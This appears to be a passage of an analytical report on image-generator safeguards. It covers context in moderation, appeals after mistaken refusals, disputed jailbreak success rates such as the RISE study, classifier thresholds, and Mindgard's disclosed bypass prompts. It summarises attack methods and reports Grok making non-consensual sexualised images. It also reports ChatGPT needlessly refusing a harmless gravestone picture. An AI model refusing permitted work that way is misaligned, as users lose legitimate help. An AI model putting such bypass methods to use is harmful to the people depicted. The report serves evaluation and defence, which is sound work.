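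OpenAI's April test gives some idea of how independent two of its checks are. In instant mode, the picture check missed 87 of the 685 violations and the prompt check missed 156. If their mistakes were independent, about 20 violations would be expected to get past both (685 × 87/685 × 156/685). The test found 27, so the checks may share some weaknesses. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives about 56, and the test found 58.

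Those results are close enough to make the simple calculation a reasonable starting point. However, they compare a picture check with a prompt check rather than with a chat model, and OpenAI didn't report a separate result for prompts that tried to persuade the system.

### Why providers want context to matter

A system that ignored every explanation would be harder to manipulate, but it couldn't apply some of the providers' own rules. In 2025, for example, OpenAI made an exception that allowed hateful symbols in educational and similar contexts, unless the user clearly praised or endorsed an extremist agenda. To tell a museum poster about the Holocaust from a recruitment poster, the system has to consider the context as well as the swastika, and sometimes that context includes the user's stated purpose.

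Copyright raises the same problem. *OVERT* includes a category of requests that involve copyrighted material for academic purposes or fair use (a US legal exception that permits some unlicensed copying). An overcautious model may refuse a teacher who wants to discuss how a famous cartoon character has changed, because it detects the character but doesn't take the lesson into account.

Whether an image is acceptable sometimes depends on the user's relationship to the person in it. OpenAI says it's hard to draw a clear line between bullying and self-deprecating humour. A user might ask for a cartoon of themselves as a clumsy penguin, or for the same cartoon of a classmate they want to mock. If the user says "this is me", the service may have no way to check. OpenAI acknowledges that some harassment will be apparent only to the person receiving it, and it lets people report abuse through its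 help centre.

Context can also give the system a reason to refuse a request. In January 2026, nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other to Grok and asked for sexualised versions. They invented stories in which the people pictured hadn't consented. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok made such pictures in 45 of the first 55 cases. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had told it that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

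A later round produced sexualised pictures in 29 of 43 cases. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests, and ChatGPT mentioned the lack of consent in one reply.

The reporters did not send matching requests without the warnings, so their test can't show whether the warnings made Grok more cautious. But the warnings weren't enough to stop it. The other services may have refused because of the warnings, the sexualised content, or both. The warnings were the clearest evidence that these edits were abusive, and a system that could never take context into account would have missed them.

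How much weight a stated purpose should get depends partly on what happens if it's false. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a battle scene "for a history lesson" and 50 of them are lying. Accepting all the requests helps 950 honest users and gives the other 50 a picture of a battle, which many of them could find in a library. If the request were for accurate weapon-making instructions, even one false claim could be disastrous. So it makes sense to be much stricter with claims about weapons research than with claims about history lessons.

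### After a mistaken refusal

An honest user can start by stating the purpose. The teacher might say that the picture is for a lesson on the Napoleonic Wars for fourteen-year-olds, and that it should show the human cost of the battle without close-ups of injuries. This makes the request clearer and gives relevant facts to any layer that can use them.

The user can also change the disputed part of the picture. The teacher might ask for exhausted soldiers and stretcher-bearers after the fighting, with no visible wounds. This is a request for a different picture rather than a disguised version of the first request, because the teacher would be satisfied if the service drew exactly what the new prompt describes.

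It can be hard to tell which part of a request caused a refusal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new AI image capabilities are genuinely amazing* describes a writer's attempts in March 2025 to get an image of a gravestone with a few lines of poetry on it. ChatGPT refused, even when the writer changed the gravestone to a stone tablet, a signpost and a coffee cup. It eventually cited a restriction on "lengthy" text, and it did draw a blackboard with the three words "Stop making sense". The problem may have been the length of the text rather than the object, but this is uncertain because ChatGPT's explanations had also changed.

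If earlier refusals seem to affect unrelated requests, starting a new conversation may help. Some refusals are due to chance, so an honest user can reasonably try the same request once more. Sending it dozens of times is less sensible, because it may look like an attempt to defeat the safeguards. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* describes the threat of account suspension as a constant feature of OpenAI's moderation of DALL·E 2.

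The remaining option is to appeal. Developers who believe an OpenAI refusal is a mistake can contact the company's help centre, according to an error message quoted in *API Issue*. The message includes a request ID that identifies the attempt. A useful appeal would give that ID, the exact prompt, the purpose, and the part of the policy that seems to allow the picture. Midjourney's 2023 system offered a quicker appeal, with automatic review of objections.

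An appeal form doesn't guarantee that anyone will consider the user's reasons. Robert Grimm, who wrote *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, appealed against Twitter's removal of a post in 2021. The form seemed to allow no more text than a tweet, and the rejection email still contained unfilled template instructions. Grimm sent a longer appeal and gave up after three weeks without an answer. Twitter wasn't an image generator, but a teacher who needs an image for Thursday's lesson couldn't wait three weeks for an appeal.

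## How often do deliberate attacks succeed, and can the figures be trusted?

Published success rates for deliberate attacks on image generators range from zero to more than 85%, sometimes for the same model. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce forbidden content. Researchers disagree about what counts as an attempt and who should judge the pictures, so two studies of the same attack can report very different rates.

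In *RISE* (2026), Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues at White Circle, an AI security company, collected human labels for about 1,300 generated pictures and used them to test the software that earlier studies had relied on to count successful attacks. They also re-ran earlier attacks, including one with a reported success rate of about 30%, and got almost no forbidden pictures.

### One set of pictures, six success rates

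An attack study can produce thousands of pictures, so researchers usually use a program, called a judge, to decide which ones break the rules. Many judges are classifiers like the ones image services use, and they make the same kinds of mistakes.

Kharlapenko and colleagues compared several judges with people on 189 DALL·E 3 pictures, checking only for nudity. The approximate counts in this table are calculated from the precision and recall they reported.

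| Judge | Pictures flagged | Flagged pictures that people also called explicit | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 53 | 53 | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with strict written criteria | 55 | 37 | 29% |
| NudeNet | 6 | 4 | 3% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 24 | 6 | 13% |
| Q16-CLIP | 111 | 30 | 59% |
| InternVL2 | 120 | 42 | 63% |

The pictures were the same in every row, so the choice of judge alone could move the result from 3% to 63%. (Even the 28% is not a real attack success rate, because the researchers deliberately included many pictures that Gemini had scored highly.)

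Gemini's total is close to the human one partly by luck, because the about 18 pictures it wrongly flagged nearly offset the about 16 it missed. On pictures from Google's Nano Banana 2, it found 91% of the violations, but only 56% of its flags were correct. The researchers therefore used Gemini to guide their attack and people to confirm the results.

A bad judge does more damage when attack software uses its scores to choose what to try next, as it often does. If the judge flags harmless pictures, the software makes more of them. One earlier attack scored 100% with its own judge and 0% with Gemini.

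Models used to judge the pictures can also refuse. When the researchers gave 582 pictures to several other models, GPT-4.1 refused 242 of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error on 261.

The human labels have weaknesses too. The people who made them belonged to the research team and had little guidance. They sorted pictures into three grades, and only "explicit" counted as a success. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

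κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people would agree half the time by chance and actually agree 75% of the time, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Kappa ranged from 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, and was 0.37 for graphic violence and 0.24 for hateful pictures. If chance agreement were again 50%, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that people agreed only 62% of the time.

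Violence is harder to judge, partly because it depends on context. The researchers mention red liquid, which could be blood or something harmless. Two people might disagree about whether a picture of Waterloo with red puddles in the mud counts as a successful attack.

### Why did the earlier results shrink?

The clearest comparison of judges comes from Kharlapenko and colleagues, who rebuilt an attack from its published description because its developers had not released their code. They ran it against an open image model with loose filtering. A judge of the kind the attack uses rated it successful on 55 of 75 prompts (73%), while Gemini, scoring the same pictures, rated it successful on only 5 (7%).

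In a second comparison, most of the apparent difference comes from counting prompts in one figure and pictures in the other. An attack called RPG-RT had a reported success rate of 31% against DALL·E 3. In the new test, NudeNet counted successes for 17 of 33 prompts (52%), while Gemini found 3 violations among 990 pictures (0.3%). Those three pictures came from at most three prompts, so Gemini's rate per prompt could have been as high as 9%, which is still far below 52%.

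Success rates also depend on the system under attack. Kharlapenko and colleagues reproduced three other methods on older open models and got success rates of 92% to 100%, close to the original claims. Against DALL·E 3, none of the three produced a picture that people confirmed as a violation. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Models, Open Risks* that most studies of this kind use a few standard models in a laboratory. A high success rate in such a study is weak evidence that the attack would work on a commercial service with several layers of checks.

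Some of the older figures may have been right when researchers published them. OpenAI may since have blocked the prompts that worked, and Kharlapenko and colleagues, who call their reproductions "best effort", did not have all the original prompts. But later changes to a service can't explain the fall from 73% to 7%, because both judges scored the same pictures.

### What White Circle's own attack achieved

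The researchers' method, also called RISE, used a publicly available language model to write its prompts. On each of the main services, it generated 2,500 pictures while searching for approaches that worked and another 1,500 using the best ones. Each prompt was used to make three pictures and counted as a success if at least one was explicit. These are the results for nudity.

| Image model | Search stage, confirmed by people | Second stage, according to Gemini | Second stage, confirmed by people |
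|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5.7% | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |

The researchers tested GPT-Image-2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, with the default moderation setting, which is stricter than the alternative. Another service, Leonardo.ai, did much worse, with a confirmed attack success rate of 40% in the search stage alone.

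News reports mostly used the 13% figure. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos* (2026), for example, gave it as the share of attempts that worked on OpenAI's image generators. The figure applies only to DALL·E 3, which OpenAI had already retired. It also leaves out the search stage, and weighting both stages by the number of pictures gives about 8%.

Each attempt also produced three pictures, so the share of explicit pictures was between 4.4%, if every successful prompt produced one explicit picture, and 13.3%, if every successful prompt produced three. As in the persuasion experiments, the number of tries greatly affects the success rate. If every picture had an independent 4.7% chance of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one violation would be about 13% in three pictures and 38% in ten. A study that allowed ten pictures per prompt could therefore report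 a success rate almost three times as high with the same attack.

The confirmed figures could also be too low. People appear to have reviewed only the pictures that Gemini flagged, so any violations it missed would be left out.

A low success rate is also less reassuring if the attacker needs only one picture. At 3.3%, a program would need an average of about 30 prompts, or 90 pictures, to succeed once. Software can easily do that unless the service detects the pattern and suspends the account.

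The researchers also tested four other subjects. Checking every flagged picture would have taken too long, so they multiplied the success rate based on Gemini's flags by the share of flags that people had confirmed in a sample. For violent pictures from GPT-Image-2, this gave 38.1% × 0.50, or about 19%. The one exception was self-injury on DALL·E 3, where people checked all the flagged pictures.

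| Subject | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity (confirmed by people) | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

GPT-Image-2 resisted attacks seeking nudity better than attacks on any other subject, which fits OpenAI's finding that its service blocks sexual prompts far more often than other prompts. The success rate for nudity is therefore a poor guide to how the same service handles hate or violence.

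These estimates are rougher than the ones for nudity. People agreed less about the labels, and for hate and suicide on the two newer models, only one person labelled the sample. The researchers also used a different language model to write the prompts for violence and self-injury on DALL·E 3, which may explain part of the difference between the columns.

### Did the newer models get worse?

In October, White Circle repeated the nudity attack on new image models that OpenAI and Google had released since the original tests. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports that the attack succeeded in 20.7% of attempts on Google's Nano Banana 2.1, compared with 9.5% on its predecessor. The rate was 7.8% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, compared with 3.3% on GPT-Image-2. Each attempt again allowed up to three chances to produce a forbidden picture.

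In the retest, the success rate rose to 2.2 times its earlier level for Google and 2.4 times for OpenAI, but results can also vary between runs of the same attack. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ran their attack several times on an unchanged test system, with different numbers of pictures, Gemini's success rate ranged from 3.7% to 5.6%, so the highest was about 1.5 times the lowest. Both increases in the retest were larger than that, so luck probably doesn't explain all of the change. Repeating the attack several times on each commercial model would give a firmer answer.

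White Circle offered two possible explanations, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or the companies may have put more effort into capabilities than into safeguards. There is no evidence yet for either explanation. OpenAI and Google did not initially respond to questions about the results.

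OpenAI's comparison of the same two generations found no significant change in how often users would see an unsafe picture. Both findings can be true because the tests worked differently. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, which shows whether a new model handles the same known attacks better or worse. White Circle's software searched for weak points and used whatever it found. If a new model blocked every prompt in the fixed set but had a new weakness that those prompts didn't test, it would get a perfect score on the fixed test, while a search might find the weakness within a few hundred pictures.

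When software searches for attacks, comparisons between models also depend on how well the search worked on each one. If the software finds an effective attack on one model but misses an equally effective attack on another, the first model looks less safe.

OpenAI's test was also too small to settle the question for nudity. Its percentages for sexual content correspond to only four unsafe pictures for Images 2.0 and two for Flare. To decide whether a difference is significant, OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which considers only the prompts on which the two models had different outcomes. If the new model failed on n prompts that the old one had handled safely, and the reverse never happened, the probability of a difference at least that lopsided by chance would be:

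p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

For n = 5 this is 0.063, and for n = 6 it is 0.031. OpenAI's cut-off was 0.05, so Flare would have needed at least six new failures on top of the original four to meet it. The total would then be 10, or 2.5 times the original number, which is slightly more than the increase White Circle reported. A real change of that size could easily have gone undetected. But failures went down in OpenAI's test, so it gives no sign that performance had got worse either.

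The retest also predates Images 2.6, which has new versions of both Flare and Sunburst, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026).

Dmitrii Kharlapenko told reporters that the industry has no agreed minimum standard for this kind of test. White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, objected that companies test the safety of their own image generators and publish the results, and he called on governments to require independent evaluations. A security company could profit from such a rule, but the disagreement between the two tests is a good argument for it. An independent tester could run both a fixed set and a search on both generations, with the same settings and judges.

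### Higher rates for other kinds of picture

Attempts to generate political images had one of the highest success rates against a commercial service. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* (2026) describes a test with 240 prompts for images of 36 public figures, including scenes such as an elected leader holding an extremist symbol. The researchers entered the prompts through ChatGPT's web interface, using three versions of the chat model with the image model OpenAI introduced in 2025.

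All 240 prompts failed when written in plain English. When they were deliberately disguised, up to 86% succeeded with one version of the chat model, and 68% and 76% with the others. A cruder disguise, with wording chosen at random, succeeded less than 32% of the time.

The zero and the 86% both come from tests of the same safeguards, so testing only plain prompts would have made the service look perfect. The 86% is the best result of a carefully designed attack on a narrow subject, so it doesn't contradict the low rates for nudity. OpenAI has also replaced the image model several times since the test.

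A figure like this also depends on whether success means getting past a filter or getting the forbidden picture. Suppose that 60 of 100 propaganda prompts pass the filters, but only 20 of the resulting pictures show a recognisable leader with the symbol. The attack's success rate is 60% by the first measure and 20% by the second. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that earlier studies mixed the two.

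General safety benchmarks can also give alarming figures. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers seven models, including two image generators. On the T2ISafety benchmark, Google's Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52% and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 had 40%. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content.

Nano Banana Pro was unsafe on 48% of the benchmark, about five times the rate at which White Circle got nudity from Nano Banana 2. The two rates are for different models, and the benchmark will find more violations because it counts disturbing pictures, while White Circle's test counts only explicit nudity. A fair comparison would also require knowing how often people agreed with the benchmark's judge.

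According to *A Safety Report*, Nano Banana Pro tended to change the request and draw something milder, while Seedream either blocked a request or let it through. When Seedream's filters failed, the pictures were often highly toxic. A safe rate would miss this difference because it counts mild and extreme violations equally.

Having people judge every picture limits the size of a study. In *Safety Evaluation of Google's Gemini Nano Banana Image Model*, two people reviewed the generator's pictures and found that it often produced unsafe ones. The study made only 24 attempts, which produced 21 pictures. For example, if half of 24 attempts succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%. The attempts also came from only eight cases, so the real uncertainty is greater.

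### Which defences made a difference?

Kharlapenko and colleagues ran an open image model with OpenAI's moderation classifier checking its pictures, and changed only the threshold for blocking them. At a loose threshold of 0.85, two earlier attacks that learned from Gemini's verdicts produced forbidden pictures 8.3% and 13.0% of the time. At a threshold of 0.05, which blocks anything the classifier scores as even slightly sexual, both rates fell to 0%.

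Retraining one of those attacks against the strict threshold didn't help, because there were almost no successes to train it on. At that threshold, 1,550 attempts produced 3 forbidden pictures, compared with 51 from 1,444 attempts at the loose threshold.

RISE still succeeded with 4.75% of its prompts at the strict threshold, according to Gemini. The strict filter stopped attacks that depended on frequent success but only slowed RISE's better search. The experiment didn't measure how many harmless requests the filter blocked, and the number could be high. A threshold of 0.05 might block a painting of a surgeon treating a bare-chested soldier after Waterloo.

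Classifiers also have gaps that a stricter threshold may not close. Xie, Xie and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* that changing harmless parts of a picture can stop a classifier from noticing nudity. This is another reason for services to use more than one kind of check. For Images 2.5, OpenAI says it also trained its reasoning monitor on collected feedback, and now judges the system more by whether harmful pictures reach users than by whether content matches a policy category.

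Companies can also quickly block a particular prompt once they learn about it, though this is a narrow fix. Kharlapenko and colleagues say that prompts written by people often stop working because of such blocks.

### Forbidden pictures that nobody asked for

In May 2026, researchers at Mindgard told OpenAI about a prompt that made ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent pictures. Axios later reported that the prompt never explicitly asked for such pictures.

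According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, Mindgard got only an automatic reply. The researchers believed OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but small changes made it work again. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted the company.

Mindgard had already published a similar report that year. *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a way of getting ChatGPT to make sexualised pictures of real and invented people. Mindgard told OpenAI about the method on 28 January and published its findings three weeks later.

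The May case differs from most attacks in this section because the request did not contain the forbidden content. Even a perfect prompt filter might not have blocked it, which left only ChatGPT's check on finished pictures, and that check evidently missed some of them.

Blocking the prompt dealt with only one wording. The problem also extended beyond OpenAI. Mindgard later used the same prompt on Grok, which, given almost no instructions, made pictures of nude women and bloody body parts.

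Mindgard's reports show that these failures can happen but not how often, because finding one prompt that works doesn't give a success rate. A benchmark of only explicit requests could miss this kind of failure.
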